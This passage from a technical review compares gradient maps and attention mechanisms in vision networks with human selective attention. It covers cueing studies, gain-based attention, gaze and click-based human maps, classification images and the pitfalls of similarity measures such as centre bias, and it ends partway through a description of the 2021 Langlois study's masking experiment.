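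The second criterion requires a trade-off. If a simple classifier computes its score as 3 times the evidence for a snout plus 0.1 times the evidence for grass, it is much more sensitive to the snout, but doubling the evidence for the snout does not change the contribution of the grass. Many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small block of a feature map. This makes neighbouring places compete, and it is probably the closest thing an ordinary classifier has to stimulus-driven attention. But the competition happens separately within each block, so a strong response to the snout does not directly suppress the response to a ball on the other side of the picture.

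An ordinary classifier does not meet the third criterion. A researcher can request a gradient map for "ball" instead of "dog" and get a different picture, but this changes only which output the researcher examines. The network computes both scores every time it runs, from the same intermediate values, so it processes the photograph in the same way. It also fails the fourth criterion for goal-driven attention, because it has no input that could tell it to look for the ball, and so no goal can change its processing.

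The gradient map does not meet the criteria either, because the network does not use it to compute the scores. Software often scales a map so that its brightest pixel is white. This scaling can make bright pixels in one part of the map seem to suppress those elsewhere, but it changes only how the map looks.

Unequal sensitivity therefore meets none of the criteria by itself. Human eyes, for comparison, resolve much more detail at the centre of gaze than at the edges, whatever the person is attending to. Helmholtz missed letters in the region where his eyes were most sensitive, so a map of their sensitivity would not have shown where his attention was.

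### A network that behaves as if it attends

The best evidence for premise 3 is a 2024 report by Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein that networks with no built-in attention mechanism can respond to cues much as people do. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI learns to pay covert attention*, they suspected a simple explanation partly because crows, archer fish and bees also show signs of covert attention, although these animals lack the parts of the mammalian brain that researchers associate with it.

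In one study, convolutional networks learned to detect a faint tilted line that could appear on the left or right of a noisy image. A box also appeared on one side, and when the line was present, it was inside the box 80 per cent of the time. The training rewarded only correct answers about whether there was a line. Without being told to favour the box, the networks became better at detecting lines inside it than outside it. As in people, more distractors made the target harder to find, and familiar arrangements of distractors made it easier.

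Such a cueing effect can arise without any limit on capacity. Imagine an ideal observer that extracts all the available information from both sides of the image. For each side, it works out how many times more likely the pixels are if a line is there than if it is not. Call these ratios L(box) and L(other). The overall evidence that the image contains a line is then

0.8 × L(box) + 0.2 × L(other)

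If half of all images contain a line, the observer should answer "yes" whenever the total is above 1. Suppose a faint line gives a ratio of 3 on its own side, and the empty side gives 0.4. If the line is inside the box, the total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.48, and the observer detects it. If the same line is outside the box, the total is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.92, and the observer misses it, even though it examined both sides equally well and made the best decision given what it knows about the box. UC Santa Barbara describes the networks' performance with cues as comparable to an ideal observer's.

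A second study by Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, examined all 1.8 million units in ten trained networks. In the early layers, units responded to the line or the box at one location. In later layers, many responded to combinations of the two, and the box had more influence on the response to the line. Some units added up evidence from both sides, as the ideal observer does. Others, called location-opponent units, were excited by a line and box on one side and inhibited by them on the other. Some units also became less active when the box appeared.

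Neuroscientists had not reported some of these types in studies of attention, so Srivastava and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the superior colliculus of mice performing a cueing task. In this midbrain structure, they found cells that were inhibited by the cue, cells that summed across locations and location-opponent cells. Chapman and Denison note that Srivastava and colleagues did not find every type in the mice. Units that combined summation for one stimulus with opponency for the other appeared only in the networks.

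The box affected more than the final decision. In *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024) trace part of its effect to the ReLUs in the last convolutional layer. For example, suppose a unit's input is −3 without a line and −1 with one. The ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so the line has no effect. If the box adds 3 to the input, the output is 0 without a line and 2 with one, and later layers can detect the difference. The box has therefore changed the response to the same line, which partly meets the fourth criterion.

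### Chapman and Denison's reply

Chapman and Denison accept that such learning might explain some behaviour that psychologists attribute to attention, especially in animals trained for a long time on one task. They give two reasons for doubting that it can explain attention in general.

One difference is that human attention is more flexible. Someone waiting for a hired car can learn that it is blue and immediately start looking for blue cars, without any training. People can also attend to a place without knowing what will appear there, and follow an instruction given well before the target arrives. The networks learned that lines tend to come with boxes, and units tuned to that combination would be of little use if the target were suddenly a blue car.

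The other reason comes from a version of the cueing task with two cues. The first cue indicates one location, the stimuli appear, and a response cue then shows with complete certainty which location the person must report on. The response cue makes the first cue unnecessary for deciding which location matters, so an observer who had taken in both locations equally well could ignore the first cue. People still do better at the location it indicated than at the other, which suggests that they took in less information from the uncued location to begin with. Srivastava and colleagues agree that a convolutional network trained on this task should not show the same effect unless it had some additional bottleneck, because nothing in the training would otherwise favour using the first cue.

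The response cue is the more serious objection, because it tests both limited capacity and a change in processing. The objection about flexibility has become somewhat weaker. In *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026) combined a similar network with a language model so that it could take cues in words, such as "attend left". The share of targets it detected was 0.098 higher after a correct cue than after a wrong one, compared with 0.102 for people. In a version with four locations, they found that the network could also use cue words that were not in its training. It could therefore follow a new instruction immediately, as long as the instruction named a location and the target was still a tilted line. Waiting for a blue car would also require it to detect a different kind of target.

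None of these networks is an ordinary photograph classifier, and the experiments show only what suitable training can produce. But a classifier may learn similar regularities from its photographs. If dogs usually appear in the middle, it might become better at recognising dogs there. Psychologists use the term "experience-based attention" for improvements in people that come from such regularities, so one could reasonably say that the classifier attends to the middle in this weaker sense. Establishing this would require comparing its accuracy for dogs in different positions, since a bright centre in a gradient map would not be enough evidence.

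### Passive and active attention

Engineers use "attention" in two senses. Passive attention is a map computed from a trained network without changing how the network processes an image. Examples include gradient maps, Grad-CAM maps, and the gradient that Zagoruyko and Komodakis define as attention. Active attention is a component that reweights information inside the network as the network processes an image.

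Hu and Jacobs built a clear example of active attention. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise single handwritten digits, and fixed its weights after it reached 92 per cent accuracy. They then added a second network that received the signal "left" or "right" and produced gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplied the first network's feature maps at its second convolutional layer. On images with two digits, accuracy at naming the requested digit was 39.67 per cent without the gates and 93.62 per cent with them. Much of the gap arose because the first network alone received no signal about which digit to name, and without that signal even a perfect classifier would be right only about half the time.

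The gates nevertheless meet most of the criteria. In 15 of the 16 feature maps, they were close to 1 on the requested side and close to 0 on the other, so favouring one digit suppressed its neighbour. Changing the signal from "left" to "right" redirected the network at once, and the change took effect well before the final decision. A second version selected by category instead of location. Given an image with one digit from 0 to 4 and another from 5 to 9, and a signal for one of the groups, it was right 90.52 per cent of the time. However, it could follow only the kinds of signal it had seen in training.

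Some networks with active attention also reproduce failures of human attention. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network in which signals travel in both directions and gate one another. The network shows effects resembling inattentional blindness and the influence of a demanding task on what people notice. A passive map could not produce these effects because it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

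### Attention weights in transformers

A vision transformer's attention is active because the model itself uses the attention weights to mix the patches' lists of numbers at each layer. In the usual design, the weights in each mix add up to 1, so increasing one reduces others. This trade-off resembles the second criterion, but for several reasons a large weight need not amount to selection in the psychological sense.

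A patch with a small weight in one mix remains part of the calculation. The transformer calculates a separate mix for every patch, usually in several parallel sets at each layer, and the patch may have a large weight in another mix. The patch's own list of numbers also usually carries over to the next layer, along with the new mix.

The size of a weight can also be misleading, because the model multiplies each weight by numbers derived from the patch, and these may be large or small. A lawn patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the mix, while a snout patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much. After the first layer, each patch's list also contains information from other patches, so a large weight on the lawn's list may reflect information from the dog patches.

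Like a convolutional classifier, an ordinary vision transformer trained to label photographs fails the third criterion because it has no input for a goal. A transformer that received an instruction along with the photograph could meet it, but one would have to check that the instruction changes how the model processes the image and that performance on the rest of the image suffers. A match between attention weights and human gaze would not establish selective attention, since the two maps can agree even if neither the network nor the viewer has selected anything.

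### Gradients as a guide to where attention would help

Lindsay and Miller found a closer connection between gradients and attention. They wanted to know how changes in the activity of individual neurons could produce the improvements in performance that attention brings. They used the network with detectors for single categories and added attention by changing the gain of its units. When the network had to look for a toaster, for instance, they multiplied the activity of each feature map by

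1 + β × v

where β is the strength of attention and v is a value for that feature map and the category "toaster". If β is 0.5 and v is 0.4, activity rises by 20 per cent. If v is −0.4, it falls by 20 per cent.

They chose v in two ways. The first used tuning, which measures how much more strongly a feature map responds to pictures of toasters than to pictures in general. This follows the feature similarity gain model, a leading theory of how attention works in the brain. The second used the gradient, calculating by backpropagation how each feature map's activity should change to make the toaster detector more accurate, and averaging the result over many images.

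Attention helped most in the later layers. At the last of the 13 convolutional layers, gains based on tuning raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points for the overlaid photographs and 22.8 for the grids, and gains based on gradients did equally well. In the middle of the network, gains based on gradients did significantly better (layers 5 to 8 for the overlaid photographs and 5 to 9 for the grids).

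A unit's preference for a category does not show how the unit affects later layers. A feature map that responds to shiny metal may be more active for toasters than for most things, yet amplifying it could also strengthen the evidence for a football helmet. The correlation between tuning and gradient was only about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the later ones. Even near the end of the network, some feature maps that strongly preferred a category had negative gradients for it, so amplifying them would have made the network less likely to choose that category.

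These gradients show where attention would help, not where it is operating. Lindsay and Miller could calculate them with β set to 0, when the network had no attention. Selection began only when they used the gradients to change the gains. The gradients were also zero for images that a detector already classified correctly, so they came entirely from its mistakes. If the gradients showed where the network was attending, a network that made no mistakes would not be attending to anything.

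The gradients in this experiment also differ from those in a gradient map. They are taken with respect to the activity of units inside the network rather than the brightness of pixels, and Lindsay and Miller averaged them over all positions in a feature map. They also kept the signs, which determined whether to amplify or suppress a feature map. A gradient map usually drops the signs, so it could not be used as a set of gains without further information.

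Lindsay and Miller may have made the task too easy for attention. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that they replaced the network's 1,000 possible answers with separate yes-or-no detectors. It argues that the brain instead keeps a general-purpose visual system and temporarily adjusts it to suit a goal, which puts more constraints on how attention can change the features.

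The brain may also set its gains partly by something like a gradient. Lindsay and Miller cite recordings from V4, a visual area in the middle of the processing hierarchy, where the correlation between a neuron's tuning and the effect of attention on it was 0.52, which leaves room for other influences. They propose an experiment in which an animal attends to the same orientation in two tasks. In one, it reports whether striped patches with that orientation are present, and in the other, it reports their colour. Attention should change the neurons' activity in the same way in both tasks if it follows tuning, but differently if it follows gradients, because different neurons are useful for the two answers. Even if the result favoured gradients, it would not explain how the brain obtains them. Networks calculate gradients by backpropagation, and *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive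 field properties, improves task performance* notes that nobody knows whether biological systems can compute anything similar.

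## How human selection is measured and compared with a gradient map

A human selection map is meant to show which parts of an image people selected. Researchers make these maps in several ways, including eye tracking and online games, and two methods can give different maps even when the same people view the same photographs.

### Gaze

A fixation usually shows where someone took in fine detail, but it doesn't show covert attention. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* points out that people can recognise the type of scene at a glance, so they may not need to move their eyes. Some fixations also have little to do with recognition, because people tend to look at faces and conspicuous objects, and they check places where an object might have been but is not.

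Gaze also depends on the task. In *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) divided 200 people into four groups that either viewed scenes without instructions, described them, counted their objects or searched for a particular object. After excluding fixations on people in the scenes, they found that the free-viewing fixation maps had an average correlation of 0.54 with the maps from describing, 0.42 with those from counting and 0.32 with those from searching. A gradient map for "dog" could therefore match the gaze of people looking for a dog but not that of people counting objects.

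### Ratings and clicks

Some researchers cut a scene into small patches and ask people to rate how meaningful each patch is. The ratings form a "meaning map", which does not depend on eye movements. However, a rater who sees only a patch cannot tell what it contributes to the scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein describe a photograph of someone changing the batteries in a remote control, in which the patch rated most meaningful shows sunglasses on the table. Removing the sunglasses barely changes how people describe the photograph, but removing the remote control changes their descriptions a great deal.

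In two online games, people choose the parts of an image that matter for recognition. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Clicktionary, in which a "teacher" sees a photograph and a "student" sees a blank screen. The teacher drags a mouse over the photograph to uncover small squares of it until the student names the object. Each new square must be close to the last, so a teacher who moves from a dog's face to its tail also uncovers some of its back.

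Players largely agreed on what to uncover. Maps from two random halves of the players had an average rank correlation of 0.88 in a round with 46 players and 0.79 in a round with 14. In a third round, the correlation was 0.85 between players but only 0.14 with maps from Salicon, a collection that uses mouse movements during free viewing as a substitute for gaze. Maps of what people select can therefore differ greatly depending on whether they are based on clicks or gaze.

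Pairing players was too slow for large collections, so *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with a convolutional network. In its game, ClickMe, the player is shown a photograph and its category and paints over the most informative parts. Each painted spot uncovers a patch roughly twice its size, and the network classifies the object from these patches alone. A round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five predictions or after seven seconds, and players earn more points for faster rounds. In total, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

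Players might learn to choose parts that help the network rather than parts that would help a person. Linsley and colleagues reply that ClickMe and Clicktionary maps of the same photographs are strongly correlated. They also kept the maps from rounds that ran out of time, 47 per cent of the total, so the collection includes choices that did not work for the network.

Researchers tested whether the ClickMe maps marked useful features by flashing partly hidden photographs to 120 people, who had about half a second to say whether each contained an animal. People who saw the parts that ClickMe ranked highest reached their best accuracy with only 6 per cent of the pixels visible, while those who saw the parts that Salicon ranked highest needed the whole photograph to reach theirs. The clicked parts were therefore enough for quick recognition, though people may also use other parts when they see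 the whole photograph.

People may not know which parts of a scene they need to recognise it. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues) describes a 2019 study in which people ranked the segments of a scene by their relevance to its category. They put the segments of the main object first and neglected the background. New participants then saw the segments one at a time, and they recognised the scene from fewer segments when the order came from a network's attribution map than when it came from other people.

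### The human counterpart of a gradient

Neither gaze nor clicks measure sensitivity to slight changes in pixels, as a gradient does, but a laboratory method called a classification image comes close. Suppose that a person has to say whether a faint stripe is present in an image covered with random noise. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, describe a common model in which the person compares the image with an internal template. If sᵢ is the brightness of pixel i without noise, nᵢ is the noise added to it and wᵢ is its weight in the template, the comparison gives a decision variable

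D = w₁(s₁ + n₁) + w₂(s₂ + n₂) + … + wₖ(sₖ + nₖ)

and the person answers "yes" if D is above some threshold. Raising the brightness of pixel i by a small amount changes D by wᵢ times that amount, so the template is the gradient of D.

Researchers cannot see the template, but they know the noise on every trial. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* describes how to average the noise on the trials that led to one answer and subtract the average for the other answer. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recommends doing this separately for each stimulus (here, the images with a stripe and those without) before combining the results.

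The method works because each noise image is the sum of a multiple of the template and a remainder that has no effect on D. If the noise is white and Gaussian, meaning that each pixel's noise is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the remainder is unrelated to the answer. Its average is therefore the same on "yes" and "no" trials, so the subtraction removes it and leaves a difference proportional to the template. For example, suppose the template is (3, 4, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a person answers "yes" half the time. If nothing else affects the decision, the expected difference is (0.96, 1.28, 0), which is 0.32 times the template.

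Real observers may not be linear, and *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* warns that the classification image may then be a distorted estimate of the template. Even then, if the noise is Gaussian, the classification image is proportional to the gradient of the probability of answering "yes", averaged over noisy versions of the image. SmoothGrad computes the same kind of average for a network if one keeps the signs of the gradient values.

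Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002), in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*, used classification images to study attention in the cueing task. If a cue makes people give more weight to one side of the screen, noise on that side should have more influence on their answers.

A direct comparison with gradient maps would therefore use classification images, but methods of this kind typically need thousands of trials per person, according to Linsley and colleagues' paper on Clicktionary. They also work best when the stimuli vary little in shape, which rules out most collections of photographs.

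Another laboratory method, Bubbles, which Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001, shows people an image through randomly placed holes. If people recognise a dog more often when a hole reveals its snout, the snout gets a high value. Bubbles corresponds to occlusion rather than to the gradient because it hides or reveals whole parts of the image. Suppose the toy detector that needs either a snout or ears sees each part half the time, independently of the other. It always succeeds when the snout is visible and succeeds half the time when the snout is hidden. The snout's value is the difference, 0.5, and the ears get the same value. The gradient at the complete photograph is zero for both.

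### Similarity measures and noise ceilings

The next step is to compare the human map with the network's map. The table describes five common measures. For all except the last, a higher value means more agreement.

| Measure | Calculation | Changes to the network's map that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two maps' values follow a rising straight line | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
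| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the values' ranks | Any change that keeps the values in the same order |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | Rescale the network's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average its values at the fixated points | The same as for Pearson correlation |
| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that a fixated point has a higher value than a comparison point, counting ties as half | Any change that keeps the values in the same order |
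| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Scale both maps to add up to 1, multiply each human value by the logarithm of its ratio to the network's value, and add up the results | Multiplying by a positive number |

A score also needs a noise ceiling, because two groups of people given the same task produce different maps. In Murlidaran and Eckstein's experiment, the free-viewing maps of two groups of 12 people had a correlation of about 0.46. For groups of this size, the correlation between free-viewing and description maps was 0.40, which is low in absolute terms but close to the 0.46 found within a single task.

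A network's map can correlate with a group's map more strongly than two groups' maps correlate with each other. If each group's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, a network's map that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would have no noise of its own, so its correlation with one group's map would be the square root of 0.46, or about 0.68. The highest correlation a network can reach also depends on how many people contribute to the human map. ClickMe averages only 2.4 maps per photograph, so its map of any one photograph may be unreliable even though the collection is large.

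### When measures disagree about the same maps

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared human gaze with three kinds of network: a 50-layer convolutional network, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba. Vision Mamba processes an image's patches in sequence, in both directions, and keeps a running summary of them. The researchers trained each kind to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions, without gaze data.

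The gaze records came from earlier studies with different tasks. For the birds, 25 non-experts studied a pair of similar species, then had three seconds to classify a photograph of one of them. One radiologist read all 1,083 X-rays. For the faces, 20 people looked freely at 120 photographs for three seconds each.

Stefani and colleagues made the convolutional network's maps with Grad-CAM and two variants that do not use gradients. For the other networks they used relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels by passing it back layer by layer. They did not test plain gradient maps. They set negative values to zero, scaled every map to add up to 1, and compared it with gaze using Pearson correlation and two other measures. If P and Q are the two maps and M is their average, these are

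Jensen–Shannon similarity = 1 − ½ [KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)]

chi-square similarity = 1 − the sum of (P − Q)² / (P + Q) over all pixels

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps. For maps with no overlap, the first equals 0 and the second −1. The table gives average results for test images. Score-CAM is one of the variants of Grad-CAM, and "frozen" means that the researchers trained little more than the transformer's last layer on the new images.

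| Images | Network | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | Convolutional, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Transformer, frozen | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
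| X-rays | Mamba | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Faces | Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Mamba | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |

For the X-rays, Mamba had the best score in the table on two of the three measures, but its maps had no Pearson correlation with the radiologist's gaze. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps marked the right region but weighted the places within it wrongly. This is doubtful, because two maps that were bright in the same small region and dark elsewhere would correlate strongly. High overlap without correlation is more likely if both maps spread over most of the image.

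A small example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an image is divided into a row of five cells, and people's fixations give the cells the values (1, 2, 4, 2, 1). A flat map, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), has a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.95 and a chi-square similarity of 0.87 with the human map, although it contains no information about where people look. If a little random speckle were added to the flat map, its Pearson correlation with the human map would average about zero. The study does not include a flat map for comparison, so its results don't rule out this explanation. Mamba was also the least accurate of the networks on the X-rays, at 63.55 per cent.

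Freezing the transformer also moved the two measures in opposite directions for X-rays. Jensen–Shannon similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, which Stefani and colleagues count as an improvement in the transformer's explanations, but Pearson correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04. Accuracy fell from 81.31 to 73.83 per cent.

The differences between networks are also hard to interpret, because the method for making the maps differed between networks. For X-rays, using Score-CAM instead of Grad-CAM more than doubled the correlation for the same convolutional network. Only one radiologist read the X-rays, so a noise ceiling can't be estimated from agreement between experts.

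### Centre bias

A map can also score well on Pearson correlation without depending on the image. Suppose that people's fixations give the five cells the values (1, 2, 4, 2, 1) for image A and (1, 3, 4, 1, 1) for image B. A map that is (2, 3, 4, 3, 2) for every image has a correlation of 0.98 with the values for A and 0.85 with those for B, because it is highest in the middle, where people tend to look.

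One control is to compare each network map with the human map of a different image. If the score does not fall, the agreement does not depend on the image. In the table, the second network's maps are (2, 1, 3, 2, 2) for image A and (2, 2, 3, 1, 2) for image B.

| Pearson correlation | Same map for every image | Maps that depend on the image |
|---|---|---|
| With people's map of image A | 0.98 | 0.58 |
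| With people's map of image B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average for the right image | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Average for the wrong image | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The fixed map has the higher average score, but swapping the images doesn't change it. Swapping them lowers the second network's score by 0.25, so its maps contain some information about where people look in each image.

Another control is to subtract the average human map from each human map, and the average network map from each network map, before comparing them. In the example, the average human map is (1, 2.5, 4, 1.5, 1), which leaves (0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) for image A. The fixed map leaves only zeros, while the second network's map leaves exactly the same pattern as the human map. For AUC, researchers can take the comparison points from where people looked in other images, so that a preference for the middle raises the values of both sets of points.

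These controls can be too strict. Murlidaran and Eckstein note that photographers usually put the most important people and objects near the centre. If a network and a person both select a dog because it is a dog, the controls will still discount some of their agreement when the dog is near the centre of the image. It is therefore best to report the score with and without the controls.

### Grids and eye movements

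In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) showed 420 photographs to 45 people. Each photograph appeared to the left or right of where the person was looking, so they had to move their eyes to see it. The researchers recorded gaze for the first 150 milliseconds after it entered the photograph, roughly the time the brain needs for a first pass through its visual areas. They compared this gaze data with Grad-CAM maps from three networks: an 18-layer convolutional network trained from scratch, the same network pretrained on ImageNet, and vNet, whose units respond to larger areas of the image in each successive layer, as in the human visual system.

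Almost all of the average fixations fell near the middle of the photograph. They also tended to fall on the side nearer the starting point, so people looked at the right side of a photograph shown on the left. The researchers attribute this to a preference for short eye movements, whereas a network makes no eye movements at all.

The maps also had different resolutions. People could look anywhere, but the brightest point of a late Grad-CAM map was limited to a 7 by 7 grid for the 18-layer networks and a 4 by 4 grid for vNet. To reduce the mismatch, the researchers divided each photograph into 16 blocks and checked whether the brightest point fell in the same block as the human fixation. The blocks matched for 17.14 per cent of photographs with vNet and 11.67 per cent with the 18-layer network.

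They compared these figures with a chance level of 6.25 per cent, or one in 16, and concluded that vNet's priorities were more like those of people. But this chance level assumes every block is equally likely. If people's fixations were spread evenly over the four central blocks, picking one of those blocks at random would match them 25 per cent of the time. The brightest points in vNet's maps were mostly in central blocks, so centre bias could explain much of its advantage.

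The blocks do not remove the mismatch in resolution either. The middle cell of a 7 by 7 grid is centred on the point where the four central blocks meet, so assigning it to any one of them is arbitrary. Oddly, the match with people was also highest in the networks' early layers, which respond mainly to edges and colours and are furthest from the decision.

### The human task and the type of image

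*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* reports an experiment in which 25 people sorted 60 images into six categories. The images showed single objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) or landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Each person went through the images three times. The first time, they named the category by pressing a key while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, they also looked deliberately at the most relevant areas, and the third time they drew an outline around the most relevant area.

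The researchers compared the human maps with Grad-CAM maps from a 152-layer network. They used Pearson correlation and the Dice score, which here is the share of overlap between the top 5 per cent of each map. Two areas of this size placed at random would score about 0.05 on average.

| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Measure | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze | Dice | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
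| Deliberate gaze | Dice | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | Dice | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary gaze | Pearson | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate gaze | Pearson | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | Pearson | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Agreement measured by the Dice score was much higher for objects than for landscapes. On this measure, drawing gave the highest agreement for objects but was roughly at chance for landscapes. Agreement measured by Pearson correlation did not differ significantly between image types, and drawing always gave the highest agreement. The paper explains that the Dice score compares only the areas with the highest values, while Pearson correlation compares the whole maps.

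In a desert scene, some people outlined nearly all the sand, and others outlined only a small patch. The combined outlines covered an average of 60 per cent of a landscape, so the top 5 per cent was a somewhat arbitrary part of a large area. Outlines of objects were more consistent, but people also looked at other things, such as boats near a lighthouse. They looked at the more distinctive upper part of lighthouses and windmills, while Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part.

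The human maps did not always agree. For objects, the correlation between ordinary gaze and drawing was 0.28, lower than the 0.55 between drawing and Grad-CAM, even though the same people produced both human maps. A researcher who used only drawings would conclude that the network selects much as people do, a conclusion that gaze alone would support less strongly. The three tasks always came in the same order, so familiarity with the images may have contributed to the differences.

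Müller and colleagues give three possible reasons for low agreement. The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution map may be unfaithful to the network, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. To learn more than a similarity score can show, they cut out the areas each kind of map marked and asked people and a network to classify the pieces. Pieces cut out using Grad-CAM were easy to recognise for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, even though Grad-CAM had overlapped most with human selection on objects in the earlier experiment.

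## The 2021 study that found gradient maps close to human selection

Most comparisons of network maps with human selection maps have found little similarity, according to the review of earlier work in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. The strongest evidence of similarity comes from Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*. They combined six kinds of human map into one, and their best network maps correlated with it at 0.71. They also found that people recognise photographs better through the right network map, and that networks classify photographs better through the right human map.

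Langlois and colleagues did not test plain gradient maps. Their three pixel-level methods are all versions of guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient.

### Six human maps of each photograph

The study used 25 photographs, including pictures of houses, cars, boats, dogs and beaches. Three of the six human measures came from new online experiments.

In the first experiment, people rated how recognisable or informative small circular patches of a photograph were. They also saw a thumbnail of the whole photograph with the patch's position marked, so they could judge the patch in context.

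The second measured how precisely people notice changes in position. A red dot appeared on the photograph for one second, then reappeared a second later in the same place or 6 pixels away, and people said whether it had moved.

In the third experiment, one person saw a dot on a photograph and tried to put it back from memory, and the next person saw the dot where the previous person had put it. Over 20 rounds, the dots drifted towards landmarks in the scene.

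The other three measures were fixation maps from an earlier eye-tracking study in which people viewed the photographs freely, searched for a particular object, or searched for salient places.

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* reports 7,810 participants, of whom 3,760 took part in a later recognition experiment or labelled the photographs for it. According to its appendix, the total is the number of completed sessions, and one person could complete several.

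The six maps differed considerably, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.86. Langlois and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the maps that captures the most variation. They reduced the weights of the three fixation maps, which were very similar, to keep gaze from dominating the result. The resulting shared component accounted for 53.3 per cent of the variation.

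| Human measure | Agreement between random halves of the data | Correlation with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Patch ratings | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Noticing that a dot has moved | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Remembering where a dot was | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Fixations (three tasks) | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

### How closely the network maps matched

Langlois and colleagues tested five network designs: AlexNet (an early convolutional network), VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, the small photographs in CIFAR-100, or the scenes in Places365. The researchers made passive attention maps for each network's top class in six ways. Three used guided backpropagation: the basic method, a version multiplied by the image, and a smoothed version that averages the results for 30 noisy copies of the image. The other three were class activation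 methods, including Grad-CAM. The researchers also tested active attention, using networks with built-in components that learn to produce masks and apply them during processing.

Some maps were speckled and others smooth, so the researchers blurred them before the comparison. For each combination of network and method, they chose the amount of blur that gave the highest average correlation with the human maps.

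| Kind of network map | Average correlation with the shared component |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.51 |
| Active attention | 0.38 |
| Class activation | 0.27 |

Smoothed guided backpropagation on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet gave the highest correlation, 0.71, while the worst combination scored about zero. The active attention maps also scored lower in comparisons between networks of similar design. A VGG network with built-in attention reached 0.53, against 0.64 for smoothed guided backpropagation on an ordinary VGG network. For two pairs of ResNets, the scores were 0.31 against 0.68 and 0.32 against 0.63. The attention masks that networks used in their processing therefore matched people less well than maps that played no part in it. The coarseness of the class activation maps that produce the masks in these ResNets may partly explain the difference.

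The method for making the map explained 35.9 per cent of the variance in agreement, averaged over the six human measures. The network's architecture explained 25.3 per cent and its training set only 1.5 per cent.

AlexNet's best maps correlated more strongly with the shared component (0.71) than with any single human measure (0.36 to 0.65). Langlois and colleagues conclude that the maps capture something common to all six tasks. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If the maps contained only the shared pattern, they should correlate at about 0.71 × 0.75 = 0.53 with the patch ratings and 0.71 × 0.42 = 0.30 with the dot-memory maps. The reported range is only slightly higher. But the calculation would work equally well for a map that was simply bright in the middle, if all six human maps shared a centre bias.

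Combining six maps also averages out some of their noise, which would by itself raise the correlation. Langlois and colleagues doubt this is the main explanation, because the individual measures were fairly reliable and differed systematically from one another.

### Recognising photographs through masks

Langlois and colleagues used the maps as masks to test whether the areas marked in both maps help people recognise what is in a photograph, which a correlation cannot show. They set the lowest half of the values in each network map to zero, then multiplied a greyscale version of the photograph by the map, which left about half of the photograph visible. People saw the result for 200 milliseconds and chose the words that best described it. In half of the trials, the mask came from a different photograph.

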